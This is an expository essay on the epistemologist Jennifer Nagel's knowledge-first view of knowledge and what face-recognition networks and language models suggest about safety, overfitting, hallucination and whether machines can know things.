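# Jennifer Nagel on Whether Language Models Can Know Things

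## Nagel's account of knowledge and her work on AI

Jennifer Nagel is a professor of philosophy at the University of Toronto. Her field is epistemology, the study of knowledge, and most of her research concerns how people keep track of what they and others know and believe. On her home page, she also lists an interest in the "epistemic and communicative dimensions" of artificial intelligence. Much of what she has argued about machines draws on a theory of knowledge she held before she took up that subject. Whether a language model (a neural network that learns to predict text, usually with further training to answer questions as a chatbot) can know anything depends in part on what knowing is.

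### Knowing and being right

Nagel (2023), in *Seeking Safety in Knowledge*, takes an example from Plato's *Meno*. Suppose you come to a fork on the road to Larissa. An expert who knows the way points left, and so does a guesser who seems just as confident and happens to be right. You would reach Larissa by following either one. Socrates professed to know very little, but he counted the difference between knowledge and true opinion among the few things he did know. Nagel notes that ordinary people across cultures draw the same distinction without training in philosophy, and there is some evidence that other primates do too. It is much harder to say what the difference consists in.

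One long-standing answer is that knowledge is justified true belief. On this view, you know that it is ten past three if you believe it, it is true, and you have good reason to believe it. The guesser at the fork has a true belief but no good reason for it, so the analysis correctly implies that he doesn't know. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to this analysis, and philosophers now call any case of this type a Gettier case. In a simple one, a woman looks at a station clock that reads ten past three. The clock has an excellent record and she has no reason to doubt it, but it stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true, and she has as good a reason for it as anyone who reads the time off a clock, yet she doesn't know what time it is.

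Cases of this type are much older than their name. The eighth-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmottara described a desert traveller who hallucinates water in a valley that happens to contain water.

### Knowledge first

Most of Gettier's readers tried to repair the definition by adding another condition. In *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson instead argued that knowledge is basic and can't be analyzed as belief plus other conditions, a view called knowledge-first epistemology. This view still allows an informative description of knowledge, and Nagel adopts Williamson's, that knowing is the most general factive mental state.

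A factive mental state is a state of mind that one can have only towards truths. If the bus hasn't gone, you can still believe, suspect or feel sure that it has, but you can't see or realize that it has. Knowing is the most general factive mental state, in the sense that anyone who sees or realizes that something is so thereby knows it. True belief also requires truth, but it isn't a factive mental state, because it combines a state of mind with a fact about the world, and the two may be unrelated. The woman under the stopped clock has a true belief of this kind, since the same clock would have given her the same belief an hour later, when it was false.

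Psychologists count knowledge as a mental state, but most recent philosophers do not, according to the abstract of Nagel's 2013 chapter *Knowledge as a Mental State* on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work. Those philosophers list only beliefs, desires, intentions and experiences such as pain.

Nagel's version of the knowledge-first view draws on psychology. She studies knowledge attribution, which means judging that someone knows a fact or the answer to a question. She thinks people recognize knowledge directly, much as they recognize a friend's face, rather than by identifying a belief and then checking whether it is true and justified.

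In a 2023 lecture, Nagel gave the example of looking at a coin in her palm. From your seat in the audience, you can't see which side is up, but you can see that she knows whether it is heads or tails. You can judge this without knowing what she believes about the coin or the fact that her belief would have to match. The judgment is useful because you now know whom to ask. Nagel (2023), in *Knowledge possession and knowledge transmission*, adds the reverse case, in which you want her to know how many coins are in your pocket and will have to show her or tell her.

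A defender of the older analysis could reply that the audience may be reasoning that whatever Nagel believes about the coin will be true and well supported, and that "knows" is just a short way of saying so. The coin example can't rule that out, but evidence from children is harder to reconcile with this reply. In *Distinctively human mindreading*, Nagel (2023) discusses a 2010 experiment by the psychologist William Fabricius and colleagues. The experimenter shows a child a sweet packet that turns out to hold a pencil, then takes the pencil out and puts M&M's in. Elmo, waiting outside, has seen none of this. The experimenter asks the child whether Elmo, when he first looks at the closed packet, will think it holds M&M's or a pencil.

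- Over 80% of the youngest children, at about three and a half, say M&M's, and their reason tends to be that there are M&M's inside.
- At four and a half, children do worse than chance. Asked to explain, they say things like "He doesn't know so he'll have to guess".
- Only at about six and a half do they fully recover, and now they give the reason an adult would: it's an M&M's bag.

Elmo is in a Gettier case, since he would have a good reason for a true belief about a bag whose contents have changed without his knowing. Nagel thinks the middle group has noticed his ignorance but isn't yet reasoning about his beliefs. That fits the view that the concept of knowledge comes before the concept of belief. The result is weaker evidence that four-year-olds can detect luck, because they may be using the cruder rule that anyone who hasn't looked inside doesn't know.

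### Safety and sensitivity

Even if knowledge can't be defined as a set of components, every case of it may share certain features. The most important of these for Nagel's work on machines is safety, the condition that a judgment made in the same way could not easily have been wrong. Ernest Sosa's 1999 formula for safety is "you would so believe only if your belief were true". The guesser at the fork fails this condition because he could easily have pointed the other way. The woman at the station fails it because she would have formed a false belief in the same way if she had looked up a minute later.

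A belief is sensitive if you would not have held it had it been false. Sensitivity differs from safety, although "if you believe it, it is true" and "if it is false, you don't believe it" are equivalent with an ordinary "if", because conditionals about what *would* have happened can't be reversed in this way. Another example of Sosa's shows why. You drop a bag of rubbish down the chute of a tall apartment building, and a minute later you believe that it is in the basement. Bags practically never snag in this chute, so your belief is safe. In any situation much like the actual one, when you drop a bag and form this belief, the bag has landed. But your belief isn't sensitive, because if the bag had snagged on the fourth floor, you would still have believed that it was in the basement. Most people will say that you know where the bag is, and if they are right, knowledge does not require sensitivity.

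Williamson has a wider version of safety. If you know something on a certain basis, then in every similar case, any similar thing you believe on a similar basis is also true. Suppose someone correctly guesses that 17 × 19 is 323. The product could not have been anything else, so the belief satisfies Sosa's formula, taken literally. But the guesser could just as easily have come up with 333, so the belief does not meet Williamson's condition.

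Philosophers have not settled how similar a case must be to matter for safety, as Nagel acknowledges. Some deny that knowledge requires safety. Sosa himself abandoned the condition for a time, then returned to it in a more elaborate form. The test cases have become strange. In one, an invisible demon tampers with a grandfather clock so that someone will form a particular belief about the time.

Piller (2019), in *Beware of Safety*, argues that having safely true beliefs serves no recognizable interest of ours. He thinks we want to be safe from error ourselves, which means being able to get the right answer to a question, whatever that answer is. This takes sensitivity to the relevant distinctions. The coin example fits his description rather well, since Nagel is worth asking because she would have had the answer whichever way the coin had landed. Nagel takes seriously the question of why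 anyone should care about safety, and in her Sosa Prize lecture she tries to answer it by looking at how face recognition works.

Safety may be necessary for knowledge, but it is not sufficient. On the knowledge-first view, a knower must also have a mental state, and a device could give safe answers without having one.

### The Locke Lectures

In May and June 2023 Nagel gave the John Locke Lectures at Oxford, six talks titled "Recognizing Knowledge: Intuitive and Reflective Epistemology". In the description in the University of Toronto's *Jennifer Nagel Gives 2023 John Locke Lectures at Oxford* (2023), she calls people's intuitions about knowledge "attractively systematic, but often disturbingly paradoxical". The central paradox is that knowledge is easy to recognize but hard to hold on to.

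Nagel (2023), in *The strange divergence between intuitive and reflective knowledge attribution*, collects evidence that attributing knowledge is easy. Two-year-olds across cultures use the verb "to know" often and competently. English-speaking children between two and five hear it 17 times in an average conversation and use it in one of every thirty utterances. In about a quarter of the world's languages, speakers must grammatically mark the source of what they say, for instance whether they saw it or heard it from someone. Children start tracking what others can see even earlier. Eight-month-olds turn to follow an adult's head even when the adult's eyes are closed, but a month or two later they do so only if the eyes are open.

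When a man glances at a working clock and reads off the time, we naturally take him to know it. If someone mentions that clocks sometimes stop, people no longer see him as knowing, though nothing about the man or his clock has changed. Nagel, Valerie San Juan and Raymond Mar published this result in 2013, and other researchers have found sceptical reactions across cultures.

Nagel explains the clash with a distinction from research on learning. In model-free learning, an animal or a program stores which actions have worked in which situations. Habits work this way, such as driving a familiar route on autopilot. In model-based learning, it builds a picture of how one situation leads to another and can then try out actions in imagination, as you do when you see a roadblock and work out another way home. Everyday knowledge attribution is fast and intuitive, but people can also step back and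 reason strategically about whether someone knows something or only believes it, and whether she might want to deceive them. Nagel (2023) argues in *Knowledge detection and the nature of knowledge* that this ability has a drawback, because we can imagine looking down on someone from a position of superior knowledge even when that person does know. Applied to the clock, this would mean that people picture a broken clock, see how it would fool the man, and become less willing to say that he knows.

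This explains where the doubt comes from but doesn't show that it is mistaken. A sceptic can reply that careful thought has exposed a lazy habit. Nagel seems to have the better argument in the clock case, because the remark that prompts the doubt contains no information about that particular clock.

Nagel also argues in the lectures that some machines have knowledge. In *Knowledge and surprise*, Nagel (2023) discusses reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, sometimes receives a numerical reward, and revises its estimates of how much reward each action will bring in the long run. She argues that once training has converged on the best way of acting, those estimates are factive mental states. They are factive because their truth keeps them stable, and mental because they guide the program's choice of action. Such agents, she says, "really do gain knowledge, in the epistemologist's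 sense of the word". They can do so without curiosity, and her example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program rewarded only for winning.

The claim is bold, and intuitions about what counts as knowledge won't settle it. A half-trained program also has estimates that guide its actions, and many of them are false. Nagel accepts that an agent can be expected to have misconceptions early in training, and she holds that the process naturally leads to knowledge. Estimates in general are therefore not factive. Only those that truth has stabilized are, and a critic may wonder whether these are a distinct type of mental state or ordinary fallible states with a good history. The claim is also limited to agents that act and learn from the results, so it does not automatically extend to a system that learns by predicting text.

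### From neural networks to chatbots

Nagel took up AI gradually. In December 2018, according to her CV (Nagel 2025), she organized a workshop on how people attribute mental states, and the participants included AI researchers. The later dates here come from her newer CV, which runs to July 2026. In 2020–21 she was research lead at the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society in Toronto. In March and April 2021 she presented "Intuitive Knowledge Attribution: Lessons from Deep Learning" to philosophers at the University of Southern California and then at Glasgow. She also presented "Knowledge and knowledge attribution in neural networks" at Oxford that April and at the Australian Catholic University in June. In June 2022, eight months before her Sosa Prize lecture, she presented "Social Learning, Natural and Artificial" at an AI conference.

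Nagel first turned to neural networks largely to learn about human recognition, as the phrase "lessons from deep learning" suggests. She has since come to study the networks themselves. From April 2024 to March 2029 she holds a Canadian research council grant of $131,036 for a project called "Epistemic Constraints for Artificial Neural Networks". Her previous grant from the council, which ended in 2022, was for work on how the concepts of knowledge and belief emerge.

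Since late 2025, Nagel's talks on AI have mostly been about conversation. She spoke on "Conversations with AI" in Toronto that October, and in her February 2026 Chicago lecture, "Natural and mechanical conversations", she argued that talking with a chatbot does not produce shared knowledge. She spoke on the same theme at the Society for Philosophy and Psychology in Baltimore in June, and McGill University's *Jarislowsky Lecture Series* (2026) announced a further lecture for 22 October. In April 2025 she listed her main research areas as epistemology and philosophy of mind. Her 2026 CV adds the philosophy of artificial intelligence and lists a book, *Recognizing Knowledge*, as forthcoming from Oxford University Press.

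## What face recognition networks show about knowledge

It is easy to tell whether a belief is safe, as with the guesser on the road to Larissa, but hard to define safety. In her Sosa Prize lecture to the American Philosophical Association in February 2023, Nagel also asks how anyone can judge on the spot that someone else knows something if safety is as complicated as philosophers' theories suggest. She then asks why we should care what would have happened if things had been slightly different.

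Nagel looks for answers in face recognition, partly because hardly anyone doubts that you can know at a glance that a good friend has come into the room. It also has difficult cases, such as secret twins and plastic surgery. And engineers have built machines that do it, so we can inspect at least one version of the ability.

### Telling people together

An average adult can recognize roughly five thousand faces, usually in under a second. Human faces are very alike, but it can be harder to see that very different photos show the same person than to tell people apart. For *Variability in photos of the same face*, Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011) downloaded 20 photos of each of two Dutch celebrities and printed them in greyscale on cards. Twenty British students each had to sort the shuffled deck of 40 by person, without knowing how many people to expect. The students typically saw seven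 or eight different people, and one saw sixteen. None of them got the right answer, although they rarely put the two women in the same pile. Twenty Dutch participants who knew the faces then sorted the same cards, and almost all made two correct piles.

The photos were therefore good enough, but the British students weren't familiar with how these two faces vary. Each face varies in its own way, and no general rule turns a front view into a profile. Memorizing photos would not solve the problem either, because the next time you see a friend, the angle, the light or the haircut will be new. Nagel therefore describes recognition as a mapping from many possible views, including views you have never had, to one person. This is already close to safety, because if you could recognize your friend only from one exact angle, you would have gone wrong had she turned her head.

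### How DeepFace and FaceNet learn

For decades researchers tried to work out in advance which measurements distinguish one face from another. A system built this way might track 100,000 sets of relationships among 27 facial landmarks and still do worse than people. Neural networks that find their own measurements did much better. Nagel discusses two of them, Facebook's DeepFace from 2014 and Google's FaceNet from 2015. Both were already old when she gave the lecture, but that doesn't affect her argument, which depends on how they learn.

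Taigman, Yang and colleagues (2014) trained their DeepFace network on 4.4 million Facebook photos of 4,030 people. It has over 120 million parameters, which are adjustable numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects the next. For each photo, the network outputs a probability for each of the 4,030 people. Its error, or loss, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the right person. If *p* is 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and if *p* is 0.1 the loss is about 2.3. An algorithm then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. The parameters come to reflect whatever has helped to identify people, without anyone specifying features such as noses or eyebrows.

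FaceNet works more directly. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network to turn each photo into a list of 128 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a "face space". Photos of the same person should land close together, and photos of different people should land far apart. The training uses photos in groups of three, and the formula for its error is the triplet loss:

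$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\, \|f(x_i^a) - f(x_i^p)\|^2 - \|f(x_i^a) - f(x_i^n)\|^2 + \alpha \,\right]_+$$

- $x_i^a$ is the anchor, a photo of some person. $x_i^p$, the positive, is another photo of that person, and $x_i^n$, the negative, is a photo of someone else.
- $f(x)$ is the point where the network puts photo $x$. All the points lie at distance 1 from the origin.
- $\|f(x_i^a) - f(x_i^p)\|^2$ is the squared distance between the anchor and the positive, which should be small. The next term is the squared distance between the anchor and the negative, which should be large.
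- $\alpha$ is a margin, which Schroff and colleagues set at 0.2.
- The brackets with a plus sign turn any negative result into zero, and the sum runs over all $N$ triplets.

Suppose the squared distance is 0.5 from anchor to positive and 0.6 from anchor to negative. The anchor is already closer to the positive, but the loss is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1, so training continues to push the two people apart. Once the squared distance to the negative reaches 0.7, the loss is zero and the triplet contributes nothing to training. The training procedure therefore has to select hard triplets, such as those with two people who look alike.

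The margin, α, is the part of the formula most like safety. If α were zero, the loss would drop to zero as soon as the anchor was even slightly closer to the positive than to the negative, and a photo could end up right next to the border between two people. The margin leaves some room for error, but only for the photos used in training.

According to Nagel, FaceNet was trained on 200 million images of 8 million people. On a standard test of judging whether two photos show the same person, it was right 99.63% of the time, compared with 97.5% for humans and about 97% for DeepFace. FaceNet used an extra step to align the faces. Schroff and colleagues report that it scored 98.87% without that step, which is still above the human score.

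### Safe and unsafe identifications

Face space can be divided into zones, one for each known person. In the simplest version, each person has a prototype, and their zone contains every point closer to that prototype than to anyone else's. Nagel argues that FaceNet's training pushes it towards this kind of division, and that safety in the network lies in this division.

A simplified case with two dimensions instead of 128 shows what she means. The prototype for person A is at (0, 0) and the prototype for person B is at (4, 0), so the border between them is the line x = 2. A photo of A lands at x = 0.5. Different lighting might have moved it to x = 1.5, but the network would still have identified A, so the identification is safe. Another photo of A lands at x = 1.9. The network identifies this one correctly too, but not safely, because a shift of only 0.2 would have put it at x = 2.1, and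 the answer would have been B.

Nagel compares the second photo to a dim side view of a minor celebrity whom you would recognize in a clear frontal shot. You can't reliably recognize the person from the side view, so even if you happen to get it right, you don't know who it is. A half-trained network has many blurred borders between zones, and its identifications near them are unsafe, but those in the middle of a zone can still be safe.

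This partly solves the puzzle about speed. Experience with varied examples has already shaped the zones so that most nearby cases are classified correctly. A new case only has to be placed in a zone, so nobody has to imagine a range of alternative situations and check each one.

High accuracy alone would not establish safety, because a correct answer at x = 1.9 counts as much toward accuracy as one at x = 0.5. Schroff and colleagues provide better evidence from tests with degraded images. They set FaceNet strictly enough that it would wrongly match only about one in a thousand pairs of different people, and measured how many genuine matches it found. It found 86.5% of them with light image compression and 81.4% with heavy compression. With images shrunk to 6,400 pixels it found 79.5%, but at 1,600 pixels it found only 37.8%. So FaceNet keeps most of its correct matches when the image changes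 moderately but loses many of them when the change is severe.

### Overfitting and direct fit

A network with millions of parameters could get its training photos right in a much worse way. Suppose all the training photos of Robert Redford, and no others, happen to have the same combination of colours in two particular pixels. A network could learn to identify Redford by those pixels. It would do perfectly in training but fail on new photos, and anyone could make it misidentify someone else as Redford by changing two pixels to those colours. Fitting accidental features of the training data in this way is called overfitting. For Nagel, a network that does this judges in a way that could easily go wrong.

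DeepFace's designers used dropout to guard against overfitting. At each step of training, every neuron in one of the last layers has a 50% chance of being switched off. Identifications that depend on a few particular neurons then often fail, so training favours features that show up in many different combinations of neurons. It isn't clear how much dropout mattered, because Taigman and colleagues saw no significant overfitting on their full collection of photos and attributed this to its size. When they used only a tenth of the photos, the error rate rose from 8.7% to 20.7%.

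More data doesn't help if all of it contains the same accidental pattern. Vandenburgh's *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) discusses a network, studied by DeGrave and colleagues in 2021, that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The positive and negative X-rays came from different collections, and the network had partly learned to tell the collections apart, from features such as the space above the patient's shoulders. It did very well on test images from the same collections, but worse when the researchers combined healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients. This is a real example of the problem with the two Redford pixels, and neither dropout nor a good test score would have exposed it.

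Why large networks generalize at all is still a puzzle. According to traditional statistics, a model with too many parameters will fit the noise in its data. A curve that wiggles through every point in a scattered cloud, for example, will predict new points badly. But researchers have found that once a model is large enough to fit all its training data exactly, making it much larger can reduce its errors on new data again.

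Nagel explains this success with an idea from Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*. Some phenomena follow a simple law. If data points lie on a parabola, for example, a few of them are enough to find the equation, which then holds far beyond those points. Hasson and colleagues call this ideal fit. Faces have no such equation, since a law of faces would have to cover genetics, ageing, optics and even customs about make-up. The alternative is direct fit, which is to sample a complex domain densely and interpolate between the samples.

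Direct fit works only within the range of the samples. Hasson and colleagues predict that if FaceNet were trained without any East Asian faces, it would do worse on them, just as humans do worse on faces of less familiar ethnic groups. Any safety the network has is therefore local. Nagel accepts this and sees it as a strength. Human face recognition would collapse if everyone started wearing latex masks, but that possibility doesn't make it unsafe now.

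DeepFace has more parameters than training data points, but FaceNet does not, although Nagel describes both networks this way. DeepFace has over 120 million parameters and was trained on 4.4 million photos. FaceNet has 140 million parameters and, by Nagel's own figure, 200 million training images. Another version of FaceNet performed about as well with only 7.5 million parameters. Her argument still holds because the only thing it requires of FaceNet is dense sampling.

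It also needs people to learn faces in broadly the same way. A single meeting gives you many views of a face that you know from the context to be the same one, as when your waiter turns back towards the table, so you can learn it without studying a thousand labelled photos. Nagel also cites an experiment in which three macaques spent their first months with carers who wore welders' masks. At six months, their brains responded normally to bodies but lacked the usual specialized response to faces, and they didn't even prefer looking at faces. This suggests that much of the ability comes from experience, at least in macaques, but it doesn't show that brains and FaceNet use the same learning rule.

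### From recognizing faces to recognizing knowledge

Nagel ends the lecture by comparing how people learn to recognize faces with how they learn to recognize knowledge. When you learn what Idris Elba looks like, she says, you assume that there is a type of view that can come only from his face, and you learn the boundaries of that type from examples. When you make mistakes, you adjust the boundaries but keep the assumption. In the same way, she thinks, people assume that there is a type of state of mind that one can have only towards truths, and they learn from experience when others are in it. A stopped clock can fool you about whether someone knows the time, just as a secret twin can fool you about a face.

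The parallel also suggests why we care whether someone knows an answer or has only guessed it correctly. The difference matters mainly when you don't have the answer yourself and need to decide whom to ask, as with the coin in Nagel's palm. This is a good reason to look for people with a well-developed ability to get such answers right, but it is less clearly a reason to value the safety of a single judgment. Piller, who thinks we want the ability to find the right answer whatever it is, could accept most of this argument.

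Nagel doesn't expect knowledge to have a reductive analysis, meaning a definition in terms of simpler things. You can't describe a friend's face well enough to pick out only that friend, because you recognize it through many subtle differences that you can't put into words. Recognizing a face is one way of knowing something, so a general account of when people know things has to cover that complexity, along with the complexity of every other way of knowing. We shouldn't expect a short list of conditions to capture all of it.

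This argument has a gap, because something can be hard to recognize but easy to define. People often spot siblings by a resemblance they can't describe, yet siblings are just people who share parents. Perhaps knowledge also has a simple nature and complicated signs. The same is true of faces, since Idris Elba's appearance is a sign of who he is, but a twin could share it. Nagel could reply that any plausible definition of knowledge will include a phrase like "could not easily have been wrong", and that the complexity returns when we try to say what this means for faces, voices or arithmetic. That seems right for definitions with this kind of safety condition, but it doesn't rule out others. The lecture therefore makes the failure of past analyses less surprising without proving that none can succeed.

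### Is safety enough?

Even if FaceNet's identifications are safe, it may not know who is in the photos. If Anna lives alone and never has visitors, a door camera that outputs "Anna" whenever anyone appears could not easily be wrong, but it doesn't recognize anybody. FaceNet is far more impressive because its output changes with the face, but this shows only that it is good at telling faces apart. On Nagel's view, knowledge also has to be a state of mind.

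At one point, Nagel glosses "recognized" as "known to be of some particular individual" when she describes how the network classifies an image. But she argues that the network has safety, not that it has a mind. In the Locke Lectures a few months later, she counted a game-playing program's estimates as mental because they guide its actions. FaceNet only outputs coordinates and takes no action based on them. Other software compares the coordinates to determine whether two photos match.

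### What counts as a small change

In the toy case, a shift of 0.2 is small because the distance in face space is small. But a change to an image that people can't see can still move it far in face space. Researchers can use such changes to make a network misclassify an image completely, and they call the altered image an adversarial example. This would be like changing a few pixels in the toy case's photo at x = 0.5 and having it land at x = 3.

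Nagel raises the problem in a note, where she suggests that a change that looks tiny to us may be large for a network, for instance because networks rely more on texture and less on overall shape. She then sets the matter aside as beyond the scope of the lecture. Her suggestion helps explain the errors, but it leaves open whether safety depends on how large a change is for us or for the network.

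Vandenburgh has a more useful answer, although it addresses whether people can gain knowledge from a network's outputs, not whether the network itself has knowledge. Safety concerns situations that could easily have happened, and the distance between images is a poor guide to these. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, almost every pixel of the X-ray might have changed, but the situation would have been nearly the same. If a hacker had replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, the two images would be identical, but the situations behind them would be very different. On this view, adversarial examples threaten safety only where someone is likely to use them. Human vision has the same weakness, since a determined trickster could paint a mule to look like a zebra.

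This answers the objection that adversarial examples make all of FaceNet's identifications unsafe. It also means that safety depends partly on the network's environment. Vandenburgh imagines a Covid detector that mistakes SARS for Covid. Its correct diagnoses can be safe in a hospital with almost no SARS patients, but the same network's correct diagnoses would be unsafe in a hospital with many. Similarly, FaceNet safely identifies a photo in the middle of A's zone only if A has no double who might easily have been in front of the camera.

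### Whether "similar case" can be defined

Safety in general faces the same difficulty of deciding which cases count as similar. Williamson accepts that the answer depends partly on whether we would say that the person knows, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*. His condition is therefore circular, and he does not offer it as a test for particular cases. Duncan Pritchard, another defender of safety, tries to avoid this circularity by requiring the belief to be true in most nearby situations and in all very close ones, but someone still has to decide which situations are close. John Hawthorne thinks that there is no neutral notion of closeness and that each choice produces a very different theory, according to 3:16 AM's *A Landscape of Tensions*.

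FaceNet does not break the circle, even though its training produces an exact measure of similarity from facts about who is in each photo, without reference to knowledge. The measure covers only faces, and it doesn't determine how large a shift counts as one that could easily have happened. A shift of 0.2 makes the photo at x = 1.9 unsafe, and a shift of 1.6 would do the same to the one at x = 0.5. To count the first shift but not the second, we need to know how much photos of A usually vary, which we can measure, and how much risk of error knowledge allows, which is the original question about knowledge.

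This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to define knowledge in terms of safety. It is less serious for Nagel, who doesn't think knowledge has such a definition and uses the networks to show how a learner could come to judge safely without one.

All of this concerns networks that recognize images. Hasson and colleagues treat an early language model, GPT-2, as a second example of direct fit. Nagel doesn't do the same, and she reaches no conclusion about language models in the lecture.

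## Can a language model know or believe anything?

### What Nagel has said

Nagel doesn't seem to have said in public whether language models know anything. She came closest to a general verdict on machines in the abstract of a talk she gave online to the Australian Catholic University in June 2021. Nagel (2021), in *Knowledge and Knowledge Attribution in Neural Networks*, observes that researchers routinely credit artificial neural networks (ANNs) with knowledge, and raises the worry that this is only a metaphor. She replies that if we look at what machine learning has in common with biological learning, "we can defend the attribution of knowledge to ANNs". Her examples are FaceNet and AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Language models are neural networks too, but she doesn't mention them, and her defence may not apply to a system that has learned mostly from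 text.

Nagel spoke directly about language models at a conference in Toronto on 24 October 2025. Her session was on how machine minds relate to human minds, according to the programme in the University of Toronto's *Who's Afraid of AI?* (2025). According to the University of Toronto's *How should we live with AI?*, she granted that these systems have "read all the books" and so might seem likely to converse better than we do. But anyone who has talked with one for a while, she said, "may have the sense that there's something missing". She described them as working in "broadcast mode", predicting the exchange instead of engaging with us. Their parameters change every six months or so, she said, but they are "not learning in real time conversational exchanges" as two people do.

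These remarks are about conversation and learning, and they don't settle whether a language model can know things. Someone with severe amnesia also learns nothing lasting from a conversation, but may still know the capital of France. Nagel offers no test for whether language models have beliefs, and she doesn't say that they lack them. What follows is therefore an inference from her general theory, and she might not accept it.

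### What her theory implies

The argument has three steps:

1. To know something is to be in a type of mental state that one can have only towards truths.
2. Training a network to predict text rewards it for matching the text, whether the text is true or false.
3. So a language model knows something only if its training still produces states tied to truth, and only if those states count as mental.

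The opening claim is Nagel's own. The claim about training follows from the error formula, −log *p*, which DeepFace also used. For a language model, *p* is the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. Training therefore rewards a language model for predicting whatever somebody wrote, whereas it rewarded DeepFace for naming the person in the photo.

Suppose 70% of the texts that discuss whether the colour red enrages bulls say that it does, and 30% say that it doesn't. If the network gives "it does" a probability of *p*, its average loss is −0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *p* is 0.7. The network therefore minimises its loss by giving the false answer the higher probability, since bulls react to the movement of the cape and not to its colour. If more writers believed and repeated the myth, the best value of *p* would rise, even though nothing about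 bulls had changed.

Such training might still produce states tied to truth. Natural selection rewards reproduction rather than truth, yet it produced animals that know things. Much text is accurate because people wrote it about things they had seen or worked out, and a network can often predict that text best by getting the facts right. For example, if it has to complete thousands of sums that weren't in its training data, adding will work better than memorizing.

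Developers also no longer rely on text prediction alone. DeepSeek, for example, trained its R1 model (2025) partly on mathematics and programming problems, rewarding it when its final answer was correct or its program passed the tests. This is reinforcement learning, the kind of training that Nagel says gives game-playing programs knowledge. If her argument works for AlphaZero, it seems to work for a model that learned to solve equations this way too. But practice at equations doesn't tie the model's answers about birthdays or treaties to the truth.

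It is less clear whether any of these states are mental. States inside a language model guide which words it produces and, when it works as an agent, which pages it opens and which programs it runs. By the standard Nagel applied to game-playing programs, that would be enough to make them mental. But a thermostat's temperature reading also guides what the thermostat does, so the standard needs a further condition, and Nagel hasn't said what that would be for a language model.

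### Why belief need not come first

If knowledge is justified true belief, we have to find out whether a model believes anything before we can ask whether it knows anything. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) show in *Defining Knowledge* that this is difficult. Under one definition they consider, a model believes a statement only if it is confident of the statement and of everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that conflicts with it. When they asked a small model, Llama 3, about platypuses, it answered that platypuses are mammals and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. Under this strict definition, Llama 3 doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. It does know this under a looser definition, which requires only that the belief usually lead to correct predictions.

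The strict test seems too demanding. Many people who know what a platypus is would still say no if asked whether mammals lay eggs, meaning that mammals generally don't.

On a knowledge-first view, we can ask whether someone knows something without first asking whether they believe it, as with the coin in Nagel's palm. But Nagel accepts that knowledge entails true belief, in the abstract of *The distinctive character of knowledge* on PhilPeople. If a model knows something, then, it also believes it, so a proof that models have no beliefs would also prove that they have no knowledge, even on Nagel's approach.

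### Four cases

We can set aside for now whether a model's states are mental and ask whether its answers are tied to truth in the way knowledge requires. Safety is the most useful test of this.

A model can get a fact wrong even when its training text repeats that fact very often. Fierro and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but completes a longer version of the same sentence with Hamburg. Its answer of Berlin would be correct but unsafe, because a small change of wording would have made it answer wrongly. Today's chatbots answer Berlin however you phrase the question, so they pass this part of the test.

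The myth about bulls raises a different worry. If the model's basis for "Berlin" is that most texts say so, the same basis leads it to falsehoods elsewhere, though it hardly ever does if the basis is only what most texts say about capital cities. Safety theorists have no agreed way to choose between these descriptions. Nagel's account of face recognition favours the narrower one, because it holds that a failure in one region of face space doesn't make identifications elsewhere unsafe. People are in much the same position as the model, since few of us have checked where the German government sits. The model would still say Berlin if Germany had moved its capital last week, but that only makes its answer insensitive, like the belief that the rubbish bag has reached the basement. The Berlin answer is the best candidate for knowledge gained from text alone.

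A rarely mentioned birthday is much harder. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. If one had been right, it would have been a correct guess, like that of the guesser on the road to Larissa.

Kalai and colleagues explain why we should expect such guesses. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a network can't work out one it hasn't seen. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a collection is a good estimate of the share that never appear, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthdays appear just once in the training text, a model that has learned only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

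Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but the usual tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, and deducting three points for each wrong answer. If its chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is *p* − 3(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 0.75.

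The model may instead have seen the birthday once, in a reliable source, and stored it. In a note to her Sosa Prize lecture, Nagel mentions an image network that researchers trained on random labels until it made no errors on the training images. It had memorized those images but couldn't classify new ones. Memorizing images doesn't work for learning to recognize faces, but memorizing is the only way to learn birthdays, and people who remember a birthday know it. So the same correct date could be knowledge in one model and a lucky guess in another, depending on how each arrived at it.

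When a model looks something up with a search tool, it relies on testimony. In the handout for her fifth Locke Lecture, Nagel says that if you irrationally trust a speaker who knows something, you end up with the truth but not knowledge. Knowledge can pass to you if you know that the speaker knows. A model that repeats whichever page comes up first doesn't gain knowledge from a good page, because it would have repeated a hoax just as readily. It would be better placed if it had learned which sources to rely on for which subjects, and would have passed over the hoax. Fierro and colleagues add that, in practice, researchers have to check that the answer came from the page and not from something the model had already stored.

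A computer-checked proof looks like the easiest case for saying that a language model knows something, though the checker provides most of the protection against error. The model writes a proof in a formal language, and a separate program verifies every step and accepts no false theorem. A model that reports the program's verdict therefore could not easily be wrong. But suppose the model wrote a thousand candidate proofs and the checker rejected 999. The model may have been in no better position to know the theorem while writing the successful proof than while writing the failures. Its position improves only once it has the verdict. If it then knows the theorem, it knows it much as you might know it from a mathematician who is never wrong.

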